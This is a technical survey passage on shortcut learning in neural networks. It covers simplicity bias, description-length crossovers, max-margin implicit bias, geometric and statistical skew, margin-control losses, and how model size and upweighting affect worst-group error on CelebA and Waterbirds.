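*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to competing features. The networks were trained on computer-drawn objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation each matched the label perfectly. At test time, the four features varied independently, which revealed the one each network had learned.

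A fully connected network, a convolutional ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour, in ten training runs each. The fully connected network and the transformer did no better than chance when the label followed any other feature. ResNet-20 also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, but none of these features fully explained their accuracy, so they must also have used something else.

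Scimeca and colleagues tested whether preferred features also take up more of the weight space. For each feature, they trained a ResNet-20 on data where only that feature predicted the label, so the network had to rely on it. They then shifted the weights by random amounts, retrained the network on data where every feature predicted the label, and checked how large a shift it took for the network to stop relying on the original feature. A network trained on colour returned to colour even after a large shift, while networks trained on shape, size or orientation switched to colour after smaller ones.

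They also connected pairs of solutions by a path through weight space along which the training loss stayed near zero. On the path from colour to orientation, networks relied on colour almost until the end. So an orientation-based solution exists and fits the training data equally well, but the nearby solutions that use colour seem far more numerous.

The researchers measured each feature's complexity by looking for the smallest ResNet-20 that could fit its training labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. This matches the order in which ResNet-20 preferred the features. Ranking the features by how large their regions were matches that order less well, since the region for shape was larger than the one for size.

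The test of region size depends on gradient descent, because each shifted network goes through 50 more passes of training. A region could be large because many weight settings in it use colour, or because training moves networks towards colour from elsewhere. Scimeca and colleagues also found flatter loss around the preferred solutions. This evidence needs care too because, as Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, rescaling a network's weights can make a flat region sharp without changing the function the network computes.

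### Learning as compression

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum description length principle to predict when a network should give up a simple feature for a more reliable one, which random sampling and the size of regions do not predict. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model, then whatever the receiver needs to correct the model's predictions. If the model assigns probability p to the correct label, that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is zero bits if the model is certain and correct, and one bit if it gives each of two labels 50%.

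Let L be the number of bits needed to describe the model. Let c be its excess cost per example, which is the average number of bits above what the best possible predictor would need. Leaving out the bits that every model needs, the total for N training examples is

L + N · c

A shortcut has a low L but a high c, and a more reliable feature is the reverse. The two totals are equal when

L_shortcut + N* · c_shortcut = L_core + N* · c_core

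Solving for N* gives the crossover:

N* = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (c_shortcut − c_core)

Below N*, the shortcut gives the shorter message. Above it, the core feature does, because it saves more bits on the labels than its longer description adds. The next table uses invented round numbers and adds a third model, which relies on a complex cue that is more accurate in training but fails when conditions change.

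| Invented example | Shortcut | Core feature | Complex cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost L (bits) | 100 | 1,100 | 9,100 |
| Excess cost c (bits per example) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total for 1,000 examples | **600** | 1,200 | 9,120 |
| Total for 10,000 examples | 5,100 | **2,100** | 9,300 |
| Total for 1,000,000 examples | 500,100 | 101,100 | **29,100** |

The core feature overtakes the shortcut at 1,000/0.40 = 2,500 examples, and the complex cue overtakes the core feature at 8,000/0.08 = 100,000 examples. More data therefore helps at first, by ruling out the simple shortcut, but later does harm, when there are enough examples to justify the complex cue's added complexity. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting data can sometimes be a safeguard.

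The formula does not guarantee that there is a dataset size at which the core feature wins. If the core feature's model in the example took 8,100 bits to describe, the core feature would need 20,000 examples to beat the shortcut. The complex cue would already beat both by then, so this learner would not choose the core feature with any amount of data.

When two features predict the label equally well, c_shortcut − c_core is zero and there is no crossover. This fits MNIST-CIFAR, where the digits alone predict every label. In Waterbirds, encoding the 4,795 training labels still takes about 1,170 bits once the background is known, by a calculation from the group sizes. Using the bird instead shortens the total description only if describing the bird takes less than 1,170 bits more than describing the background. Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining should make this easier, because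 a pretrained network already contains part of the description.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues made another version of Colored MNIST, in which the task was again to tell low digits from high ones. Each image came from one of two environments. In one, red indicated the higher digits and green the lower ones, and in the other the colours were reversed.

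In the first experiment, the digit always determined the label. One environment supplied three quarters of the images, so colour alone predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, leaving 0.81 bits per label unexplained. As the theory predicts, networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more images relied on the digits.

The second experiment tested how more data can do harm. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited predictions from the digits to 85% accuracy. They also wrote a watermark into the last column of pixels, chosen from 50 random patterns in one environment and a different 50 in the other. A network that memorizes all 100 patterns can identify the environment and combine it with the colour to infer every label. Reliance on the digits peaked at intermediate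 amounts of data. With more data, the networks relied on the watermarks instead, which would mislead them in a new environment.

To predict where these switches should occur, Marty and colleagues estimated the model cost L separately for each feature, using data in which all the other features were random. They trained a new network on each of a series of growing datasets and measured its loss on the examples that followed. L is the total number of extra bits that these partly trained networks needed compared with the final one. For example, if a network guessed on the first 500 examples and then predicted every label with certainty, L would be 500 bits.

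The researchers then varied the reliability of colour and digits and the number of watermark patterns. The networks switched to the digits earlier when the colours were less reliable, and to the watermarks earlier when the digits were less reliable. More watermark patterns delayed the switch. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 and lay close to the line where they are equal. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed over gradually. Marty and colleagues explain that their candidate models each use a separate set of features, while a real network can use some of each.

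This is strong evidence that the trade-off governs the choice, at least for small fully connected networks on this task, but weaker evidence that the explanation is independent of gradient descent. No training method appears in the formula, but L measures how many examples a network needs to learn a feature by gradient descent. The experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which of several features it will use. That isn't true by definition, since the features could have interfered with one another in other ways.

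The noisy linear feature of Shah and colleagues would be a harder test of the theory. It carried no information in 10% of the examples, so relying on it requires 0.1 more bits per example than relying on a slab, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 training examples. As a computer program, a seven-band slab needs six cut-off values instead of one, which adds far fewer than 4,000 bits. A learner that minimized description length would therefore have used a slab, but the networks did not. This result fits the theory only if a slab requires more than 4,000 extra bits when measured by learning speed, which nobody seems to have checked.

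### Changing the bias through the architecture

If the architecture helps to set the bias, changing the architecture should change what a network learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, by Teney and colleagues, covers several tasks besides the image datasets that suit ReLU, and reports that activation functions favouring more complex solutions performed better than ReLU on these tasks. The paper adds that "complexity" alone does not fully describe which solutions a network tends to learn.

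In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) made similar changes to CLIP, a much larger pretrained model. In two convolutional versions, they replaced ReLU with a smoother function controlled by a parameter β, where β = 1 is the ordinary ReLU. In a vision transformer, they multiplied the layer normalization scale by a constant. To measure the bias, they gradually replaced either the low or the high frequencies of one image with those of another and recorded how much the logits changed. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was 1.6 times as sensitive to low frequencies as to high ones, and the ratio rose to 2.4 at β = 0.6.

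They tested the networks on CIFAR-10, on two later collections of similar photographs (CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2), and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs. The iWildCam figures are F1 scores, which penalize both missed animals and false alarms.

| Test | ResNet-50, ReLU | ResNet-50, smoother | ResNet-101, ReLU | ResNet-101, smoother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
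| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| iWildCam, same conditions | 42.5 | 46.2 | 44.4 | 48.0 |
| iWildCam, changed conditions | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 30.9 |

The smoother networks used β = 0.7 for the CIFAR tests and 0.9 for iWildCam, the values with the best average results. The stronger bias improved nine of the ten scores, but the gains are modest. Chang and colleagues also chose β using the same results they report, so the comparison favours the smoother networks.

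For the vision transformer, they conclude that iWildCam needs a weaker bias. The score under changed conditions rose from 24.7 to 26.6 when they weakened the bias, but it rose by the same amount when they strengthened it, so the run at the original setting may have been unlucky.

These gains do not contradict the result on the coloured digits, where the shortcut was known to be simpler than the core feature and a weaker bias helped. A stronger bias should help if the unreliable features are the complex ones, like the watermarks, though none of the tests on CLIP isolates a shortcut.

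Strengthening the bias also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with small disturbances designed to cause errors. Under an attack that follows the network's gradients, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41% to 27% at β = 0.7. Part of this drop may reflect a better attack, since a smoother function gives more useful gradients. Disturbances made with the smoother ResNet-50 also misled a ResNet-101 slightly more often, lowering its accuracy from 55.3% to 53.5%.

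## Why maximizing the margin can favour a shortcut over a perfect feature

Cross-entropy training continues after a network has fitted every example, and the share of weight space that a function occupies does little to explain what happens in this phase. For linear classifiers, an exact result describes the solution that this continued training approaches. It shows how training can favour a shortcut over a core feature that is just as simple and always predicts the label correctly.

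### The direction that training approaches

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers on separable data, meaning that some weight vector w classifies every training example correctly. They multiply each example x by its label, +1 or −1, so a correct classification always means that the score w·x is positive. After t steps of gradient descent on cross-entropy loss, the weights are

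w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the minimum-norm vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The first term eventually dominates, so the weights approach the direction of ŵ. An example's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the norm of w, so ŵ also has the largest margin. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

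Examples with high scores hardly affect the gradient, so late in training only the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, still move the weights. The weights end up as a weighted sum of these support vectors.

Convergence is very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving the error left after 1,000 steps means training for about a million steps in total. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while its validation error improved only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

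Whether training converges to the maximum-margin direction depends on both the optimizer and the loss. On a simple dataset, the Adam optimizer did not converge to it. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradient descent does for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails.

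Researchers usually treat this bias as an advantage. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how it can explain why trained classifiers work on new data. Standard bounds guarantee low error for large-margin classifiers, but they assume that the new data resemble the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose we train a linear classifier on two examples with three input features: a core feature, a shortcut, and a noise feature that appears in only one of the examples. We multiply each example's features by its label.

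| | Core | Shortcut | Private noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority example | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Minority example | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Weights of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the others give both examples a score of 1, with a squared norm of 1. The minimum-norm solution, about (0.41, 0.30, 0.39), gives the same scores with a squared norm of only 0.41. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is therefore 1.56 instead of 1.

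The shortcut helps with the majority example, and the noise compensates for the harm the shortcut does to the minority example. This keeps the norm smaller because the norm adds up squared weights, so several small weights add less to it than one large one. The shortcut is also twice as large as the core feature, so it needs only half the weight for the same effect.

A new minority example will not contain the same noise. Its inputs are (1, −2, 0) and its score is about −0.18, so the classifier gets it wrong, although one that used only the core feature would classify it correctly.

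The classifier gets new minority examples wrong only if the noise is larger than about 2.3. Without noise, the minimum-norm solution uses only the core feature, because any weight on the shortcut would lower the minority example's score. If the shortcut were no larger than the core feature, the classifier would get new minority examples right however large the noise was. A second minority training example with its own private noise of 3 would also prevent the error. The classifier would then have to memorize two exceptions, the shortcut's weight would fall to 0.23, and a new minority example would score 0.06.

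### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers use shortcuts even when the task is easy. In the tasks they studied, the core features always determine the label, and a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes. The shortcut takes only two values and, within each class, is independent of the core features.

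They began with a dataset like the worked example but without noise. Its four possible points combine a core feature of ±1 with a shortcut of ±B. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, however often the shortcut agrees with the label, so correlation alone can't explain the failure.

With real images, larger training sets are harder to fit. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the smallest norm needed to separate MNIST digits using only core features grows with the number of images. They suspect that larger samples contain more unusual images. A classifier can then keep its norm smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and fitting only the few minority examples with the core features. They call the difference between the norm needed to fit the minority and the norm needed to fit all the examples a geometric skew.

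Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority examples divided by the norm needed to fit all examples, both using core features alone. If the shortcut is ±1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ shortcut weight ≤ 1/r − 1

Reversing the shortcut lowers an example's score by twice this weight, so an example with a score of 1 changes class if the weight is above 0.5. The lower bound guarantees a weight that large only when r is below 1/16. When r is close to 1, the upper bound keeps the weight close to zero.

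Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight on the shortcut need not cause errors, and they give an example of a classifier with such a weight that still reaches 100% test accuracy. The worked example with two exceptions is another such case. Whether the classifier makes errors depends on how the shortcut's contribution compares with that of the true core feature, and Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem doesn't separate the core feature from memorized noise.

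However, their experiments show substantial errors. They trained a maximum-margin classifier on 50,000 random features of MNIST digits plus a shortcut. The more often the shortcut agreed with the label in training, the less accurate the classifier was when they reversed the shortcut at test time. In a dataset for estimating obesity from 20 features, they made the use of public transport a shortcut by choosing 581 training examples in which it matched the label and 10 in which it did not. The classifier was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the shortcut matched the label and 57.2% accurate on the others. A classifier trained on the original data made no test errors.

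They also tested ResNets, whose accuracy dropped by at least 10% when coloured lines matched the class in half of the CIFAR-10 training images but not at test time. In another experiment, they randomly tinted about 99.9% of the cat and dog photographs bluish and the rest greenish. Colour did not predict the label, yet accuracy fell by at least 20% when every test image was greenish.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the blue and green channels. Subtracting the green channel from the blue one leaves a copy of the photograph at about 90% of its original strength in a bluish image, but a negative in a greenish one. Greenish images therefore mislead a network that uses this difference. The failure diminished when 10% of the training images were greenish. A shortcut can therefore exist even when no visible property predicts the label.

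### Statistical skew

Even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, gradient descent may stop long before it gets there. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. Consider again the four points, with B = 1 and a shortcut that agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples. With a simpler loss that behaves similarly, e^(−m) for an example with score m, and weights that start at zero, the shortcut's weight at time t is

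½ · log[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

For p = 0.9, the shortcut weight rises to about 1.1 and stays there. The shortcut loses influence only because the core weight keeps growing, from 6.4 at t = 1,000 to 13.3 at t = 1,000,000. Training a thousand times longer therefore only halves the ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight, from 0.17 to 0.08. The network learns the shortcut in the first steps, when all examples have similar influence, and later gradients are too small to remove it quickly.

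The leftover weight causes no errors on the four training points. It becomes harmful if the shortcut is stronger at test time than in training, or if the core feature is weaker.

To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry of the data, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. But networks trained with the duplicates lost more accuracy than those trained without them when the researchers changed the strength of the shortcut or its relation to the label. This happened with a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained without duplicates also lost some accuracy,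 which the researchers suspect has causes specific to neural networks.

The two skews need different remedies. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend weight decay or repeating minority examples against statistical skew. Weight decay helps training reach the maximum-margin solution faster, but this doesn't help if that solution uses the shortcut. For geometric skew, they propose scaling down the scores of minority examples when calculating the margin, so that the classifier has to fit them more strongly. In the worked example, requiring a score of 2 instead of 1 from the minority example would be enough, because a new minority example would then have a positive score, 0.08. This remedy requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

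### Memorizing exceptions with noise

Puli and colleagues studied a larger version of the worked example, a linear dataset with a perfect core feature, a shortcut ten times as large, and 298 inputs of random noise per example. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples until the training loss was around 10^−9. On new examples, it was about 90% accurate when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% accurate when it didn't, so it had used the noise to memorize the training examples where the shortcut was wrong.

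Their proof shows why the classifier can memorize the exceptions this way with hardly any effect on the majority. Suppose there are k exceptions and d inputs, and the classifier's noise weights are the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each exception's score then rises by an amount proportional to d, because the sum contains its own noise vector. For any other example, the noise terms mostly cancel and change the score by only about √(kd), which is much smaller than d when d is large compared with k.

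The theorem guarantees that the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature when fewer than a tenth of the n training examples are exceptions, d is at least of order k log n, and the shortcut's size is at least of order √(d/k). New exceptions are then classified correctly at most half the time.

The theorem can hold even when there are more examples than inputs, so this kind of shortcut learning does not require an overparameterized model. But the constants in the proof are so large that a dataset of this kind would need more than 80,000 examples before the guarantee covered even one exception. The evidence that the effect occurs in ordinary-sized datasets comes from the experiment. Puli and colleagues also found the effect in a network with 200 hidden units, which was still below 50% test accuracy after 40,000 passes through 3,000 examples.

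Weight decay did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 inputs, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to only about 50%, and larger penalties lowered it again. This is consistent with the worked example, where the solution with the smaller norm uses the shortcut and the noise.

### Losses that keep the scores equal

A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same score. Puli and colleagues call this a uniform margin. Cross-entropy has no such preference, because raising any score lowers the loss. They therefore tested four losses, which they call margin control, that fall until an example's score m reaches a certain value and then rise again. One of them is spectral decoupling, the penalty on squared logits. The others are:

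| Loss | Change to cross-entropy | Score with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | Replaces m with m · (1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | About 1.28T |
| σ-stitch | Replaces m with 2u − m when m is above u | u |
| marg-log | Adds λ · log(1 + m²) | Depends on λ |

T, u and λ are hyperparameters. For σ-damp, the paper gives the best score as 0.278T, but that is the maximum of the damped score, which occurs at m = 1.278T.

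Puli and colleagues compared these losses with two methods that first train an ordinary network and use it to guess which examples contradict the shortcut. Just Train Twice (JTT) then trains a second network with more weight on these examples. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains its second network to represent examples with the same label similarly, even if their guessed groups differ. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs. In each cell, the first number comes from tuning with group labels and the second from tuning without them.

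| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |

The margin-control losses improved on ordinary training in every case. Their advantage over JTT and CNC is clearest without group labels, where those two-stage methods did worse than ordinary training in three of six comparisons. They were also faster, taking about 20 minutes for one pass through CelebA, compared with 80 for JTT and 180 for CNC. The comparison may understate CNC's performance on Waterbirds, because the original CNC paper reported a better result using an unusually large weight decay.

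These results support the losses more than the theory behind them. The proof that equal scores rule out the shortcut does not cover overparameterized models, and all the networks in the table are overparameterized. In the worked example, which has three inputs and two examples, the shortcut solution already gives both examples a score of 1, so a loss that only equalizes scores would not rule it out.

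One observation about ordinary training fits the theory better. The best ordinary CelebA network, chosen after 13 passes through the data with a large learning rate and weight decay, had a loss of about 0.4 both on examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and on the exceptions, where it did not. A run with a lower learning rate had a higher loss on the exceptions and a much lower worst-group accuracy. Similar losses mean similar scores, though the better network may also have done well because training stopped before it memorized the exceptions.

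### When removing a shortcut lowers accuracy

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that when a small norm leads a model to use a shortcut, removing the shortcut from the inputs can reduce accuracy, even if the core features fully determine the answer.

Their simplest example is a regression with two core features, z₁ and z₂. The correct answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the answer is 2. Because z₂ is 0, this example gives no information about the effect of z₂.

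Without the shortcut, the minimum-norm solution is 2z₁, with a squared norm of 4. With it, the solution is z₁ + s, with a squared norm of 2. Since s contains z₂, the second model predicts 2z₁ + αz₂. Its weight on z₂ is off by |α − 2|, while the model without the shortcut is off by 2. Removing the shortcut therefore increases the error when α is strictly between 0 and 4, makes no difference when α is 0 or 4, and reduces the error otherwise.

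So the shortcut acts as a guess about directions that the training data do not cover, and the guess can be good or bad. Khani and Liang prove that we cannot determine which it is just from knowing that the data are balanced so that the shortcut and the label are independent. They also show that removing one of two shortcuts can increase reliance on the other, whose weight rises from 2/3 to 1 in their example.

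To test this on real data, they gave models the shortcut's value as an extra input and then removed it. In Double-MNIST, the task is to classify the left of two digits, and the shortcut is the right digit's label, which matches 90% of the time. In CelebA, the task is to detect lipstick, and the shortcut is earrings. The third task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is words for demographic groups. The labelled training sets had only 500 to 1,000 examples.

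| Dataset | With shortcut | Without shortcut | Without shortcut, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| CelebA | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

The average losses were small, but the results differed widely between groups. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people who wore only earrings, but fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for those who wore both earrings and lipstick. Part of the average loss is unsurprising, because the shortcut was still informative in the test data and the models had little data to learn the core features from. On Double-MNIST, the gap shrank as the training set grew.

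Self-training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the shortcut to label more examples, then trained a model without the shortcut on the original and new labels. The second model can learn the useful part of the first model's predictions from the core features, and its own predictions do not change if the shortcut changes at test time.

### Input margin and internal margin

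Shah and colleagues found that their networks relied on the simplest feature and had boundaries very close to the training examples, although combining several features would have given a much larger margin. This need not contradict the maximum-margin result, because they measured distance in input space, and for networks with hidden layers a small weight norm does not guarantee that this distance is large.

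*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) covers networks, including many ReLU networks, whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all weights are multiplied by c. Once such a network fits the training data, further training moves its weights towards the direction of a candidate solution to a minimization problem. The problem is to minimize the total squared weight while giving every example a score of at least 1. A candidate satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution. The margin is therefore the score relative to the size of all the weights, including those that form the internal features.

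*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that minimizing the norm can lead to a small input margin. Suppose there are 1,000 perpendicular training examples, each with 3,000 coordinates and a length of √3000, or about 55. Two ReLU units can together compute a linear function that gives every example a score of 1. Their total squared weight is about 2.7, and moving an example by a distance of 1.7 is enough to reach the boundary. The paper also constructs a network with a separate hidden unit for each example. This network withstands any change up to about 13.7, but its total squared weight is about 2,000. Minimizing the norm therefore favours shared units, even though they make the network less robust.

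For two-layer ReLU networks of any width and nearly perpendicular examples, their theorem shows that every candidate solution has this weakness. One small disturbance, added or subtracted depending on the class, changes the predicted labels of all the training examples. The proof covers only a limited number of examples, but in experiments the same disturbance still changed almost all the labels when there were far more examples than input dimensions.

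Maximizing the internal margin can also coincide with simplicity bias. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained on symmetric data that a line can separate. The networks used leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small part of negative inputs. They proved that training reaches the largest possible internal margin, and their analysis helps explain why networks favour linear solutions. But they found that a simple change to the data can lead training to a linear classifier whose margin is not the largest.

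Even a linear classifier can have a poor input margin. Soudry and colleagues point out that if a constant input supplies the intercept, training minimizes the squared intercept along with the squared weights, so the resulting boundary may not be the one farthest from the data. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves that the margin can fall below the optimum when the training points lie in a low-dimensional part of the input space.

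Real training also stops after a finite time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a late phase in which the norm grows and the direction slowly rotates towards the maximum-margin direction. A network can therefore have almost no training loss and still be far from the maximum-margin direction, which makes small input margins hard to interpret. When Pezeshki and colleagues trained for longer on the two crescents, the boundary stayed close to the points. The internal margin may have favoured this boundary, or the extra training may still have been far too short to move it.

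## Larger models on CelebA and Waterbirds: when added capacity increases reliance on shortcuts

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can fit every training example only if it has enough parameters to memorize the examples the shortcut gets wrong, so larger models might rely on shortcuts more. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training models of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds.

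A small group has little influence on the average loss in ordinary training, so Sagawa and colleagues used upweighting. This divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all four groups count equally. On CelebA, an image of a blond man then counts about 52 times as much as one of a non-blond woman. The method requires a group label for every training image.

For CelebA, they trained a ResNet-10, a small convolutional network, and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed ResNet-18, randomly combined the resulting numbers into 1 to 10,000 new features, and trained only a linear classifier on these features. The table shows worst-group test error.

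| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighting, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Upweighting, models with zero training error | Over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Ordinary training, any size | Over 50% | About 44% |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so someone choosing by that measure alone would have picked the largest ones. The best small models still had worst-group training errors of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. The large models fitted every blond man and every waterbird on land in the training set, but had their highest test errors on these two groups.

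Compared with the last row of the table, the other two rows show that added capacity cancelled the benefit of upweighting. Without upweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, so a larger model had little robustness to lose.

### Counting the examples to memorize

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the failure to a preference for solutions that memorize fewer examples. They illustrate this with a simulation of 3,000 points, in which the label and the shortcut are each +1 or −1 and agree 90% of the time. The core feature and the shortcut each have 100 coordinates. Each core coordinate is the label plus noise with variance 100, and each shortcut coordinate is the shortcut's value plus noise with variance 1.

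Averaging 100 coordinates divides the noise variance by 100. The averaged core feature is therefore the label plus noise with a variance of 1, and it has the wrong sign for about 16% of the 3,000 examples, or 476. The averaged shortcut has almost no noise but gives the wrong label for the 300 minority examples, so a model that uses it has to memorize 300 examples, compared with 476 for a model that uses the core feature.

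By this count, relying on the core feature leaves fewer errors to memorize once the minority exceeds 16% of the data, so the switch falls near 84% majority. But the count weights all errors equally and ignores differences in norm. If the noise in different examples is perpendicular, raising one example's score by k through memorization adds an amount proportional to k² to the squared norm. Correctly classified examples that score less than 1 also need some memorization. Accounting for both effects moves the switch only slightly, to about 87%.

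A model can also use both features. In the simulation, the worst-group error of large models levelled off at around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. A model that used only the shortcut would get nearly all minority examples wrong, so the large models must still have used the core feature to a considerable extent.

The other simulations fit the argument. When the two kinds of group were equally common, large models had lower worst-group error than any of the small ones. When Sagawa and colleagues made the shortcut noisier without changing the core feature, increasing model size did harm only while the shortcut was at least as informative as the core feature. When they replaced the shortcut with pure noise, a large model did best.

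### The theorem and its two norm bounds

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. In their setup, the core feature and the shortcut are each a single number, and each example has N further inputs that contain only noise. When N is large, each example's noise vector has a squared length of about σ², and the classifier can use it to memorize that example with hardly any effect on the others, as in the dataset of Puli and colleagues.

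Their proof compares two kinds of classifier that give all n training examples a score of at least 1. With γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ as positive constants, and n_min as the number of minority examples, the smallest squared norms satisfy

shortcut without core feature: ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min/σ²

core feature without shortcut: ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ · n/σ²

The first bound uses a classifier with a weight of about 1.31 on the shortcut, which is enough for every majority example. A minority example may then score as low as −1.6, so the classifier uses that example's noise vector to raise its score by 2.61. This adds about 6.8/σ² to the classifier's squared norm. The total squared norm grows only with the number of minority examples.

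The second bound holds because increasing the weight on the core feature can't correct its sign. If the core noise has a variance of at least 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in at least 16% of all examples. The classifier has to memorize these, so its norm grows with the size of the whole training set. If the minority is rare enough, the shortcut gives the smaller norm. The full proof also covers classifiers that mix the two features, and shows that the minimum-norm solution memorizes at most one in 200 majority examples, too few for it to fit the training data without the shortcut.

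The theorem concludes that, for large enough N, the maximum-margin classifier very probably has a worst-group error of at least 2/3. Without the noise inputs, an upweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4, given unlimited data and a noiseless shortcut. (It should be about 16%, since upweighting makes the shortcut uninformative and leaves only the core feature.)

The conditions are extreme. They require at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, whereas Waterbirds has only 19. They also require at least 100 minority examples, so the training set must contain more than 200,000 examples. At that size, the standard deviation of the shortcut's noise can be at most about 0.06, compared with at least 1 for the core feature.

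The argument also depends on the core feature being noisy, but in Waterbirds the bird's species always determines the label. The noise would have to come from the model's difficulty in recognizing the bird. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a core feature could instead be accurate but complex, so that using it requires a large norm, and they leave that case open. Puli and colleagues use linear examples to show that a model can rely more on a shortcut than on a perfect and simple core feature if the shortcut is large enough.

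### Upweighting and subsampling

Once a linear classifier can fit all the training data, further training moves it towards the maximum-margin solution, and weighting the examples doesn't change that solution. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and duplicates leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged.

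The loss function shows how the effect disappears. For a high score m, cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), and

52 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 3.95))

Giving an example a weight of 52 has the same effect as lowering its score by about 4. That reduction matters when scores are around 5, but much less when they have grown to 100. Upweighting can therefore help early in training and still fail in the limit.

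Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the model. If the loss instead falls like 1/m, where m is the score, giving an example a weight of 52 is equivalent to dividing its score by 52, however large the score grows. They proved that gradient descent on such a loss approaches a direction that depends on the example weights. When they trained neural networks on CelebA and an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, their loss beat upweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

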